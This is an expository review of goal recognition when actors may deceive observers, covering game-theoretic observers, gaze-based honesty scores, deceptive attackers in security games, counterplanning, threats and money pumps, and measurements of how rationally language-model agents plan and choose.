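| Extra moves available to an actor going to B | Longest ambiguous stretch, open grid | Longest ambiguous stretch, with the barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 6 | 9 | 9 |

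The barrier works perfectly against optimal actors, but an actor with two moves to spare can get around it by stepping left and then going up. Keren and colleagues found the same threshold in their own example, an airport hall with two gates, where a barrier helps only if the budget is below 2. Still, an actor on the grid that wants to remain ambiguous now has to waste two moves, and the rationality measure eventually falls.

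This approach also lets the observer interpret behaviour more cautiously. An observer who knew that actors going to B might take six extra moves would still consider B a possible destination after nine moves of the longer deceptive route, however probable the cost-based formula made A.

Keren and colleagues searched for useful changes in four kinds of planning problem. They removed up to four possible actions and allowed each actor up to four extra moves, except in the logistics problems, where both limits were two.

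| Type of problem | Problems improved | Average reduction, in moves | Searches completed within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation | 42% | 1.67 | 58% |
| A second grid benchmark | 61% | 2.78 | 24% |
| Logistics | 87% | 4.51 | 40% |
| Stacking blocks into words | 35% | 1.30 | 23% |

Most of the searches ran out of time, so better designs may exist for many of these problems.

An actor may also stay ambiguous by mistake. *Stochastic Goal Recognition Design Problems with Suboptimal Agents* (Wayllace and Yeoh, 2022) considers actors that choose a limited number of suboptimal actions, in environments where the results of actions depend partly on chance. Without this limit, an actor could wander forever without revealing its goal. Wayllace and Yeoh assume keyhole recognition, so their actors make errors but don't try to mislead anyone.

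The experiments covered 39 problems. When the observer could see everything and actors could choose one suboptimal action, removing a single action shortened the expected ambiguous stretch in 20 problems, and removing up to three did so in 23. With two suboptimal actions, the figures were 16 and 19. The experiments also tested improving the sensors of observers with a poor view so that one chosen situation became fully visible. With one suboptimal action allowed, this helped in 18 problems, and in 12 of those it helped as much as making every situation visible. A single well-placed camera may therefore be more useful than a barrier, and it doesn't obstruct anyone.

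The main difficulty is computation. Some problems had more than half a million permitted ways of behaving, and in one domain only the smallest problem finished within the 52-hour limit. Kasumba, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Data-Driven Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents*, train a neural network to estimate the length of the ambiguous stretch, which lets them compare designs much faster. They also replace the optimal actor with a model of how people move. They collected moves from 200 people on small grids and tested their predictions on participants left out of training. The learned model predicted 84% of moves, compared with 71% for a model that assumes people take shortest paths. Some of the moves the shortest-path model missed may have been on other, equally short routes.

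Another 200 people then walked through 30 grids, either in their original form or after one of three redesigns. The redesign that used the learned model produced the least overlap between people going to different goals and made their goals easiest for an inference program to identify. But the participants had no reason to hide their goals, and Kasumba and colleagues assume that people's behaviour stays the same, whereas a deceiver who studied the new layout would behave differently.

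### Evidence from gaze

An observer can also look for evidence that is harder to fake than a route. People tend to look at things they are about to act on, so Le and colleagues recorded their participants' eye movements as well as their routes. Participants played three rounds of ten maps. In the first round, they simply went to the goal. In the second, they chose misleading routes. In the third, they knew that an observer would use their gaze to infer their goal, and tried to mislead the observer with both their gaze and their routes. The table gives the average probability of the true goal.

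| Evidence | Honest | Deceptive route | Deceptive route and gaze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route only | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Gaze only, taken at face value | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| Both, with gaze taken at face value | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| Both, corrected for dishonest gaze | 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.41 |

The correction uses a score called the honesty degree. Le and colleagues reason that people who want an observer to notice a decoy stare at it for unusually long, as footballers do when they take a penalty and look at the side they don't intend to shoot at. An ordinary look lasts about 300 milliseconds, so they set the threshold slightly higher, at 350:

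```
honesty degree = 1 / (1 + e^(0.05 × (looking time in milliseconds − 350)))
```

A 300-millisecond look scores 0.92 and a 400-millisecond look scores 0.08. The observer multiplies each goal's probability by its score, then normalises. If the score is low, the observer also gives more weight to other goals that the person could have watched with peripheral vision.

The formula compares the total time a person has spent looking at a goal with a threshold based on the length of a single look, so two ordinary looks at the same place would count as almost certainly dishonest. This may be why the correction reduced the average probability of the true goal from 0.62 to 0.43 when people were honest and the observer used only their gaze.

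In the third round, the correction undid the damage from misleading gaze but added almost nothing to what the route already showed. Its main benefit was that the observer settled on the right goal earlier.

Gaze was far more useful in a second study, which used recordings of 40 people playing Ticket to Ride, a board game about building railways between cities. In one round, players did not know that their opponent could see where they were looking, while in the other they knew and tried to mislead. Using only the players' moves, the observer assigned the true intention an average probability of 0.20 when gaze was natural and 0.12 when it was deceptive. Adding corrected gaze raised these averages to 0.54 and 0.59, respectively.

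Le and colleagues think the difference lies in memory. A player can easily remember one red square on a small map, but has to keep checking a complicated network of railway routes. Gaze is most revealing when the actor needs to look at its goal to make progress, because the actor then can't hide its interest without playing worse.

### Each side anticipating the other

A player who knew the formula could defeat it by glancing only briefly at decoys. An observer who expected this could stop trusting brief glances, and the player could adapt again. The same cycle of adaptation happens with routes.

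Suppose the observer again locks one of the two doors after the actor's sixth move, which adds 10 moves if the actor is going there. The move up from S is still blocked, and A and B are equally likely. The actor wants a short trip, and the observer wants it to take as long as possible. The actor either starts towards its goal or takes one false step, then goes up on that side. The table gives the total number of moves.

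| | Observer locks the door on the actor's side | Observer locks the other door |
|---|---|---|
| Actor starts towards its goal | 20 | 10 |
| Actor starts with a false step | 12 | 22 |

A naive observer locks the door on the actor's side, so a clever actor takes a false step first and finishes in 12 moves. If the observer expects the false step, it locks the other door, and the actor needs 22 moves. If the actor expects that, it walks towards its goal without the false step and finishes in 10. The observer should then go back to locking the door on the actor's side, which restarts the cycle. Thinking further ahead doesn't end the cycle, because every choice is a mistake if the other side predicts it.

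Game theorists settle it by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing only its own. Here both sides have to choose at random. The observer locks the door on the actor's side six times out of ten. An honest start then averages 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 10 = 16 moves, and a false step averages 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 22 = 16. The actor takes a false step half the time, which makes the observer's two options equally good too.

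An observer who follows this strategy averages at least 16 moves, whatever the actor does. The naive observer gets 12 against an actor who knows how the observer reasons, so giving up the naive assumption gains 4 moves. But against an actor who always walks honestly, the naive observer gets 20 and the equilibrium observer still gets 16. The naive observer therefore does better on average as long as fewer than half of the actors are deceivers.

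Without the barrier, the average at equilibrium is 15, because the actor can climb column 4 without any extra moves and leave the observer to guess. The barrier therefore gains the observer one move, even though it did not shorten the ambiguous stretch for an actor with two moves to spare.

An equilibrium specifies how each side should act, but the observer may still not know where the actor is going. In this game, an actor that starts left is equally likely to be going to A or B, so the observer learns nothing about its goal by watching it. The calculation also assumes that both sides know the possible goals, how likely each one is, and the penalty for every move and delay. If the observer is wrong about any of these, it may no longer be guaranteed its 16 moves.

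### An intruder on a map

In *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, Ang, Chan and colleagues (2017) calculate strategies of this kind for larger maps. At each step, an intruder moves to a neighbouring place and the observer secretly chooses one target to guard. The observer scores points whenever it guards the intruder's target and can also score for each step the trip takes. The intruder loses whatever the observer gains, and scores when it reaches its target.

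In a game between an intruder and an observer that guards targets, the intruder provably only has to solve a shortest-path problem once the observer has fixed how likely it is to guard each target when the intruder is in each place. The cost of leaving each place includes the chance that the observer is guarding the intruder's target at that moment. The intruder is therefore still cost-sensitive, so an observer that expects deception can keep the principle of rationality, but its cost model must include the intruder's cost of being recognised.

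Ang and colleagues consider only strategies that depend on the intruder's current location, so their method, like the plain exponential formula, ignores how the intruder got there. This keeps the calculation manageable, because the number of strategies that also use past movements grows exponentially. They argue that the intruder's location already carries much of the information about its intentions, but they leave open whether an observer with a memory could do better.

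They also let the observer alter the map. In one example with two equally likely targets, the observer scores 10 points for each step it spends guarding the right one and expects a total of 30.0. If it can first add a 10-point penalty to any three connections between places, the best choice raises the expected total to 43.3, and a faster approximate method raises it to 40.0. Earlier recognition may account for only part of the increase, because the observer also gains if the intruder incurs a penalty or takes a longer route to avoid one.

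### Observers that learn from repeated encounters

An observer that meets the same actor many times can learn which routes lead to which goals without working out an equilibrium. If the actor usually goes to B after starting left, the observer will begin to treat a step left as evidence for B, even without a theory of deception.

Cao and colleagues tested this with a neural network as the observer. They first trained it on honest shortest paths, then showed it 400 trips by an actor with five possible goals. On each trip, the network estimated the probability of each goal from roughly the first half of the route. The researchers then gave it the true goal and the full route, and updated it before the next trip.

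Of the actors compared, those that always used the same method of deception did well at first, because the observer had never seen anything like it. But the observer steadily got better at identifying their goals, and by the last trip it did so early in the journey. An actor that adjusted its route after every trip also became less effective, because it was always responding to an observer that had since improved. The most successful actor also updated its starting strategy after every second trip, to prepare for the way the observer was learning. Throughout, the observer assigned the lowest probability to this actor's true goal, though its routes were slightly longer.

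In a further test, a pirate used the observer's predictions to chase the actor. Cao and colleagues compared the results after 50, 200 and 400 earlier encounters. The pirate caught every kind of actor more often as the observer gained experience, but the increase was slowest for the best deceiver, which prepared for the observer's learning.

The experiment gave both sides generous feedback. The actor learned the observer's estimate after each trip, which a real enemy would keep secret, and the observer always learned the true goal. The reason for the best actor's success is also uncertain. Cao and colleagues' theoretical argument relies on a second-order term that describes how the actor's route affects the observer's learning, but the program they tested leaves out second-order terms to save computation. The actor may have done well partly because it varied its routes, which gave the observer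 no fixed pattern to learn.

### Attackers who falsify what a defender learns

When an observer is learning from an actor's behaviour, the actor has a reason to behave misleadingly. Researchers have studied this in security games, where a defender decides how often to guard each target, and an attacker watches the guards before choosing where to strike. Security agencies use this kind of model to schedule patrols, including at Los Angeles airport. The defender needs to know how much the attacker values each target, and can try to learn this by changing how often it guards each one and seeing how the attacker responds.

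*Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) includes an example in which one guard protects two targets, here called the vault and the warehouse. The defender loses 1 if an attack on either target succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on the vault and 1 from a successful attack on the warehouse.

| | Attacker behaves truthfully | Attacker pretends to value both equally |
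|---|---|---|
| Time the guard spends at the vault | 75% | 50% |
| Attacker's average gain from the vault | 0.75 | 1.50 |
| Defender's average loss | 0.25 | 0.50 |

If the attacker is truthful, the defender guards the vault three quarters of the time, which makes the two targets equally attractive to him. If the attacker pretends that both targets are worth 1 to him, the defender divides the guard's time equally and the attacker's gain doubles. He can keep pretending indefinitely, because he behaves exactly like someone who does value the targets equally. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019) describes this imitation as probably the simplest and most natural form of deception in such games, and the one expected to be most common in practice.

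Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do as well as possible by leading the defender to play its *maximin* strategy, which gives the defender the best result against the worst possible attacker. The defender could have worked out that strategy without observing anybody, so it gains nothing from learning.

The remedy is to make the attacker act on the preferences he pretends to have. Suppose the defender infers that the attacker values the two targets equally, but guards the warehouse 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who really valued them equally would attack the warehouse. An impostor has to do the same or reveal his deception, and he gains only about 0.5, less than the 0.75 he would have gained by being truthful.

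More generally, the defender commits in advance to a policy that fixes its response to each set of preferences it might learn. The attacker, knowing the policy, then chooses which preferences to imitate. This stops the regress because the defender moves first and can't change its policy later, but it requires the attacker to know the policy and to act consistently with the preferences it imitates. In randomly generated games, the defender did significantly better with Gan and colleagues' policies than by ignoring the manipulation. Gan and colleagues adapted one of the policies from a model of bounded rationality in human players, so a defender facing this kind of deceiver can gain by deliberately acting as if its own rationality were limited.

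## How a rational agent's predictability is used against it

The deceivers described so far exploited observers who assume that actors are rational. An opponent can also exploit an agent's rationality itself. If an agent reliably takes the most efficient route to its goal, anyone who knows the goal and how efficient each route is can predict where the agent will be and get there first. An opponent who can make routes more or less efficient can also steer the agent.

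### Getting there first

Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues (2018), in *Counterplanning using Goal Recognition and Landmarks*, describe a program that infers an opponent's goal and then stops the opponent from reaching it. The program looks for landmarks, which here are conditions that every plan for a goal must meet at some point. It works in four steps:

1. It estimates the opponent's goal with Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method.
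2. It lists the landmarks for the most probable goal. If several goals tie, it keeps only the landmarks they share.
3. It discards any landmark that it has no means of blocking.
4. From the rest, it picks the earliest one that it can reach at least as soon as the opponent, and plans how to get there.

In one example, the police know that a terrorist will leave the city by the airport, the train station or the bus terminal, and they can set up only one checkpoint. A camera spots him at a junction that suggests he is going to the airport. He has to pass two more junctions, and the police can reach either of them, or the airport, before he does. They choose the nearer junction, to stop him as early as possible.

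In the earlier grid with a wall to the right of the start, the cell to the left of the start, (3,0), is a landmark of this kind. Every route to A or B goes through it, so a guard who gets there first can stop the actor without knowing its goal. On the open grid, the only cell the actor must still pass through is its goal, so the guard has to know whether to go to A or B.

An opponent can't avoid a landmark by taking a longer route, because even wasteful plans include it. The opponent's preference for efficient plans matters at the first step, when the program infers the goal, and again when it calculates how soon the opponent could arrive. An opponent who takes longer than necessary only gives the program more time, so wasting effort helps mainly if it hides the goal.

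Pozanco and colleagues tested the program on ten random problems of each type, after it had seen between 10% and 70% of the opponent's actions. The table gives the number of problems out of ten in which the program, using a planner that finds optimal plans, identified the goal and the number in which it blocked the opponent.

| Opponent's task | Goal identified, 10% seen | Goal identified, 70% seen | Blocked, 10% seen | Blocked, 50% seen | Blocked, 70% seen |
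|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking computers | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Delivering packages | 6 | 9 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| Crossing a city, 4 possible destinations | 5 | 9 | 6 | 8 | 9 |
| Crossing a city, 10 possible destinations | 3 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Stacking blocks | 2 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| Crossing a grid with locked doors | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Waiting makes the opponent's goal clearer but leaves fewer places to block the opponent. In the delivery problems, the program identified more goals after seeing 70% of the actions but blocked slightly fewer opponents, although with ten problems a difference of one or two means little. In the block-stacking problems, it sometimes picked the wrong goal and still succeeded, because the right goal shared a landmark with the wrong one. It did worst on the grid, where it rarely identified the goal and needed 4.5 actions on average to block the opponent,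 compared with one in every other type of problem.

This program stands still until it has found a landmark to block. The one in *Anticipatory Counterplanning* (Pozanco, E-Martín and colleagues, 2022) starts moving at once, towards the position closest on average to all the places where it might have to intervene, with more weight given to places that matter for several goals. A police car would head for the middle of the map, which is a mistake if it started near the airport and the terrorist is going there. On average, though, moving early helped. In 100 problems of each type, the share of opponents blocked rose from 30% to 50% in a police chase, from 30% to 70% in block-stacking, from 70% to 80% in a game about Mars rovers, and from 70% to 90% when two companies competed to hire graduates. Even a program that moved at random while it waited did at least as well as one that stood still.

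The opponents in these 2022 tests followed optimal plans and never changed them, even when the police were on the way, so they were about as predictable as opponents can be. Pozanco and colleagues did not test opponents that try to mislead the program, and leave that for future work.

### The courier and the ambusher

If an agent has several separate routes to its goal, an opponent who wants to intercept it has to know which one it will take. The opponent can easily predict this if the agent always minimises cost.

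Suppose a courier can take either of two roads, one costing 10 and the other 11. An ambusher can wait on only one, and an ambush adds 20 to the courier's cost. He has to choose before the courier sets out, but he knows how the courier makes decisions.

| Courier's choice | Ambusher waits on the cheaper road | Ambusher waits on the dearer road |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper road | 30 | 10 |
| Dearer road | 11 | 31 |
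| Either road, by tossing a coin | 20.5 | 20.5 |

If a courier always takes the cheaper of two roads, an ambusher can wait there every time, and each trip costs the courier 30. Always taking the more expensive road is no better, and neither is alternating, because the ambusher can alternate too. If the courier chooses by tossing a fair coin, its expected cost is 20.5 wherever the ambusher waits. Any other odds are worse against an ambusher who knows them. For example, if the courier takes the cheaper road 60% of the time, the ambusher waits there and the expected cost rises to 22.4.

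So the ambusher exploits regularity, whether or not the regular behaviour is efficient. Game-playing programs can exploit other regularities. *Strategy-Augmented Planning for Large Language Models via Opponent Exploitation* (2025) describes a planner that matches its opponent to a point in a predefined space of strategies. It also mentions an earlier program, Agent-Pro, that tracks whether an opponent plays aggressively or conservatively.

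The courier should still toss a fair coin if the more expensive road costs 20 instead of 11. Its expected cost is then 25, compared with 30 if it always takes the cheaper road and the ambusher knows this. The odds stay the same because the courier chooses them to make both roads equally good places for an ambush, and an ambush adds 20 on either one. The ambusher should adjust to the difference in cost, waiting on the cheaper road 52.5% of the time when the other road costs 11 and 75% of the time when it costs 20.

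An observer who knew about the roads but not the ambusher would wrongly conclude that this courier doesn't care about cost. On half of its trips, the courier takes the road that costs twice as much, so the observer would set the rate parameter, β, to zero. But if the ambusher went away, the courier would take the cheaper road every day.

### Is the courier irrational?

Cost-based goal recognition treats the cost of an action as fixed, but the courier's costs depend on what the ambusher expects it to do. The road with the lower listed cost has a cost of 10 if the ambusher expects the courier to take the other road, and 30 otherwise. This seems to show that always choosing the lowest listed cost is a poor definition of rationality, rather than that rationality is a handicap. The courier that tosses a coin does as well as it can on expected total cost. It also obeys Newell's principle, which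 allows it to select either road because both lead to its goal.

The definition doesn't explain why the courier should toss a coin, even if the risk of ambush is counted as part of each road's cost, much as Ang and colleagues do for their intruder. If the ambusher uses his best strategy, both roads then cost 20.5 on average, so neither is wasteful. Taking the same road every day would also cost 20.5 for as long as the ambusher kept to that strategy. The courier should toss a coin because, if he always took the same road, the ambusher would soon change his strategy.

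Tossing a coin to choose a road insures the courier against being predicted, but raises its average cost when nobody is predicting it. With no ambusher, the trip costs 10.5 on average with the coin and 10 by the cheaper road. If the ambusher also chooses a road by tossing a coin, the averages are 20.5 and 20.

A robot can use randomness to hide its goal. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) describes a robot whose actions fit several candidate goals equally well. An adversary with a copy of the robot's program can run it once for each goal and see which run reproduces the observed actions. To prevent this, the robot picks a candidate at random and runs the program as if that were its true goal. With five independent candidates, even an adversary with unlimited computing power has at most a one-in-five chance of identifying the true goal.

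Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi give other examples of behaviour that looks irrational but is useful. A program that learns by trial and error has to take some actions at random, because if it always repeated what had worked best so far, it might never find anything better. An observer would think any one of these actions wasteful, since the benefit appears only over the whole course of learning. Some programs also accept a lower expected gain to limit their worst possible loss. In a method by Ganzfried, a player does this to a degree that depends on how likely its opponent is to be rational, because an equilibrium strategy can do badly against an opponent who isn't following one.

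### Threats

A threat, like an ambush, relies on predicting what the victim will do. Suppose a robber demands 10 and threatens to do 30 worth of damage if he doesn't get it. He can count on getting the 10 if he knows that his victim believes the threat and will choose the smaller loss. He has nothing to gain by threatening someone he knows will refuse whatever happens.

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argues that predictability can make rationality a weakness, so people in a conflict do not always gain by being "inalienably and manifestly rational". A person could defeat an extortionist by drugging himself, getting a court to impound his assets, or breaking the hand he uses to sign cheques. An old English law made it a serious crime to pay tribute to coastal pirates. Under a secret ballot, a voter can't prove how she voted, so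 nobody who threatens her can tell whether she obeyed.

Most of these people are rational. Someone whose assets a court controls reasons as well as before but has fewer options. Schelling says only that a theory *could* represent such defences as impairments of rationality. These defences all work because the person making the threat can see that it won't get him what he wants. Real irrationality can have the same effect, but it has other effects too.

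The philosopher Derek Parfit discusses a case based on Schelling's work in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001). A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless the man unlocks his safe. Unlocking it is also dangerous, because the robber may then kill the whole family to reduce his chance of being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane. The robber can see that threats no longer work and that the man cannot call the police, so he has less reason to kill anybody.

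Taking the drug is clearly rational, but Parfit asks whether the man's behaviour under its influence is rational too. David Gauthier, whom Parfit is arguing against, thinks an act is rational if it results from a disposition that is in the person's interests. Parfit objects that the drugged man burns his manuscripts *because* he wants to preserve them. Gauthier replied that such crazy acts are useful, since they convince the robber that the man is immune to threats. Parfit therefore changes the story so that the robber watches the man take the drug and knows its effects. Burning the manuscripts now achieves nothing, yet it is still rational on Gauthier's view, which Parfit finds very hard to believe. He concludes that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, but that the resulting acts are still irrational.

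Parfit's conclusion fits how an observer would have to treat the man. The principle of rationality explains why he takes the drug, but not what he does a minute later. An observer who arrived after he took it would look for a goal that burning manuscripts serves, and any goal the observer found would be wrong. The courier, by contrast, makes no mistake by taking whichever road the coin selects.

### What it costs to ignore threats

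Parfit's other story shows how badly this kind of protection can go wrong. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can hide his dispositions from the other. One has a bomb and becomes someone who always carries out his threats, hoping to enslave the other. The other preserves his freedom by becoming someone who always ignores threats. In a careless moment, the man with the bomb threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other man ignores him, so he carries out the threat and they both die.

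A disposition to ignore threats gives full protection only if it has no exceptions. If an agent ignored all threats except disastrous ones, an opponent who knew this would make disastrous threats. But ignoring disastrous threats as well can be fatal.

Remaining indifferent to threats also harms the agent. Parfit points out that if the man with the safe had to choose between permanent sanity and permanent madness, he would do better to stay sane and hand over the gold. Taking the drug is a good idea because it wears off. Pretending to be mad would be better still, so Parfit has to stipulate that the robber would see through it. In practice, people who make threats know that their victims have a reason to pretend, and may carry out a threat to find out whether they are pretending. Someone who really is indifferent to threats but can't convince others of it has all the disadvantages of the disposition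 without its protection.

Other people can adopt the same tactic. The man with the bomb on the island has already done so, since carrying out a threat that would kill him is as irrational as ignoring one. A reputation for being unreasonable is as useful to a blackmailer as to his victim. Schelling asks who backs up when two trucks full of dynamite meet on a road wide enough for one. If one driver has visibly disabled his reverse gear, the other will probably back up. If both have disabled theirs, neither can back up, and both are worse off than if neither had.

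### Money pumps

The ambusher and the robber both exploit an agent that consistently prefers lower costs. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, economists have come to treat rationality as much the same thing as consistency. But the money pump, a standard argument for consistency, shows that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited too.

Suppose a courier prefers a motorbike to a bicycle, a van to a motorbike, and a bicycle to a van, and will pay $1 for each exchange it prefers. It starts with a bicycle. A dealer who knows its preferences sells it a motorbike for the bicycle and $1, then a van for the motorbike and $1, and then the original bicycle for the van and $1. The courier has paid $3 to get back to where it started, and the dealer can begin again. This money pump works only if the courier judges each exchange separately. A courier that noticed the pattern could stop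 trading, but only by turning down an exchange it prefers.

Consistent preferences would protect the courier from the dealer, but not from the robber, who relies on a victim that will always pay 10 to avoid losing 30. Inconsistent preferences about vehicles wouldn't protect the courier from the ambusher either, if the courier still took the cheaper road every day. Whether an agent can be exploited depends on what its opponent can predict and how he can use that prediction, so neither consistency nor inconsistency is safe in itself.

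The courier tosses a coin to choose its road, so it may take the cheaper road on Monday and the more expensive one on Tuesday for no apparent reason. Someone who records its trips might mistakenly conclude that its preferences are inconsistent. A dealer could check by offering to let the courier switch roads for a fee of 1. The courier will refuse, because both roads cost 20.5 on average as long as the ambusher uses his best strategy.

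## How well language-model agents fit the assumption

An agent built on a language model receives a goal in words and pursues it by calling tools, for example to search the web or edit a file. Inferring its goal from its actions requires the same premises as inferring the goal of an agent moving on a grid. The agent must aim to reach its goal efficiently and be able to find efficient plans, its goal must be among those the observer considers, and it must not choose its actions to influence what the observer infers. Researchers have tested all of these premises on language models since 2025, though usually to answer other questions.

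### Finding the cheapest plan

In *CostBench*, Qian, Su and colleagues (2025) gave ten models travel-planning tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that suits a user's preferences. Each task is a fixed sequence of steps. A model can do the steps one at a time, each with its own tool, or use composite tools that do several consecutive steps in one call. Each single-step tool has a random cost between 15 and 25. A composite tool costs the sum of its parts plus or minus a random amount, so some composite tools cost less than the separate steps and others cost more. The model sees all the costs, and its objective is to finish the task at the lowest total cost.

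If a composite tool exists for every run of consecutive steps short of the whole task, there are 15 routes through a five-step task and 127 through an eight-step one. The table gives the percentage of tasks in which the model's calls exactly matched the cheapest route. The last row shows the result for a simple rule that picks the tool with the lowest average cost at each step.

| | Right answer, 5 steps | Cheapest route, 5 steps | Cheapest route, 8 steps |
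|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 92 | 96 | 75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 84 | 35 |
| Qwen3-32B | 91 | 34 | 6 |
| Simple rule | – | 11 | 3 |

GPT-4o gave the right answer in 90% of the five-step tasks but found the cheapest route in only 14%, hardly better than the simple rule. It was pursuing the goal it had been set, but an observer who assumed it was following an optimal plan would usually have been wrong.

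An exact match is a stricter test than cost-sensitivity, which allows near misses. When Qian and colleagues excluded runs with repeated or unnecessary calls, GPT-5's average excess cost on the eight-step tasks fell by about 90%. So GPT-5 usually took a low-cost route, and most of its excess cost came from occasional mistakes.

Models also found the lowest-cost route more often when the researchers increased the random part of the composite costs, which made the routes differ more in cost. A Boltzmann formula predicts this improvement.

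The formula fits errors on longer tasks less well. Qian and colleagues counted how many of the possible routes each model wrote out before choosing. Models that listed more routes did better, and all of them listed a smaller share as the tasks grew longer. A model that has missed the best route will not take it, however much better that route is than the others. This error comes from limited planning, which the rate parameter, β, doesn't describe.

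In another version, the costs changed partway through without announcement. GPT-5's score dropped by about 20 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by almost 40, and in the hardest condition GPT-5 matched the cheapest route only 35% of the time. Banning a tool altered the best route more than changing the costs did, but it lowered scores less, probably because the agents were told about the ban. An observer who knew the new costs and assumed that the agent had noticed them would think it was being wasteful when it was still acting on the old costs.

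These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores probably understate the ability of newer, stronger agents. The task included keeping costs down, so the experiment measures whether agents can find low-cost plans when asked. Repeating it with newer models would still not show whether agents prefer such plans when nobody asks for them.

### Choosing between known options

Gambles test an agent's preferences without requiring it to search for a plan. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), models chose between a gamble and a sure option. The table gives the percentage of trials in which each model took the gamble, grouped by whether the gamble's expected value was above, below or equal to the sure option's.

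| Model | Gamble worth more | Gamble worth less | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97 | 6 | 26 |
| Grok 4.3 | 97 | 9 | 38 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94 | 10 | 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84 | 11 | 32 |
| GPT-4o mini | 83 | 54 | 57 |

The newer models nearly always took the better option, so an observer who assumed that they maximise expected value would seldom be wrong. But when the options were equally good, all of them except GPT-4o mini favoured the sure one. An agent with this preference might walk to a gate instead of taking a shuttle that is faster on average but sometimes very late. An observer who compared only the average times would count the walk as wasted effort.

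The results also depend on how researchers present the choice. In a different condition of the same experiment, Kimi K2.5 took the better gambles only 74% of the time and the worse ones 26%. *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025) found that models show patterns familiar from prospect theory, the psychological theory that people choose differently when they face losses than when they face gains. The effect of the wording differed greatly between scenarios about sport or military activity and scenarios about economics or careers.

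Bini, Cong, Huang and Jin (2026) tested several families of models with experiments designed to reveal human biases. In tasks about beliefs, the large advanced models often gave rational answers. In tasks about preferences, the models became more like people as they became more advanced. That is hard to reconcile with GPT-5.2's nearly perfect choices, unless the model calculates when a gamble's amounts and probabilities are stated but answers as a person would when given a story. Telling the models to be rational reduced their biases. So an observer who estimates β from one kind of problem has little reason to trust that estimate in another.

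### Effort towards the given goal

An agent may be capable of pursuing a goal well and still not do so. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate ability from effort by comparing an agent's score with the score its own abilities would allow:

```
goal-directedness = (actual score − random score)
                    / (score its abilities allow − random score)
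```

Suppose two blocks picked at random make a tower 15 cm high on average, and an agent's abilities would allow 18 cm. If the agent's towers average 16.5 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5, because it achieves half the improvement over random choice that its abilities allow. An agent with poor abilities can still score 1 if it makes full use of them.

In one task, the agent gets three to five blocks and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a single measurement is typically off by about 10%. To find out how well an agent could do given its abilities, the researchers separately had it estimate the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then simulated an agent that chose its two blocks using height estimates with errors of that size.

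Most of the eight models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and continued without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, although no block was taller than that.

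One possible explanation is that the model's goal of building the tower was weak. Another, which Everitt and colleagues point out, is that developers may have trained their models to keep outputs short and finish promptly. If this training disposes the agent to avoid extra measurements, stopping early may be rational. The observer would then be wrong about how strongly the agent is disposed to avoid them. Behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right, for the reasons Armstrong and Mindermann gave. A system prompt urging Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

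The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and mostly kept that order in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This is encouraging because an observer could measure a model's effort on known goals and use the result when the goal is unknown. However, the models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often invented the environment's responses.

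Arghal and colleagues (2026) tested a language model crossing a grid. They found that neither intermediate goals nor changes to the grid that kept the difficulty the same disrupted the agent, but irrelevant features that resembled goals did affect its behaviour. An observer who counted such a feature among the possible goals would treat a step towards it as evidence that it was the agent's goal, when the agent had only been distracted.

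### Scattered and systematic errors

β suits independent errors better than recurring ones. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of each kind language models make. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

```
error = bias² + variance
error-incoherence = variance / error
```

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the target, and variance is how much its behaviour differs from one attempt to the next. Suppose three agents are each meant to stop in column 4 of a grid, and the error is the squared distance from that column.

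| Where the agent stops | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always column 6 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Column 4 or 6, equally often | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Column 2 or 6, equally often | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The first agent behaves exactly as if its goal were to reach column 6. The last agent is also wrong every time, but no single destination explains its behaviour.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. Errors became more scattered as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were still more scattered, though about as accurate.

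Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions their errors were at least as scattered, though this trend was noisy. In a simpler experiment, the researchers trained models of various sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, meaning that they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

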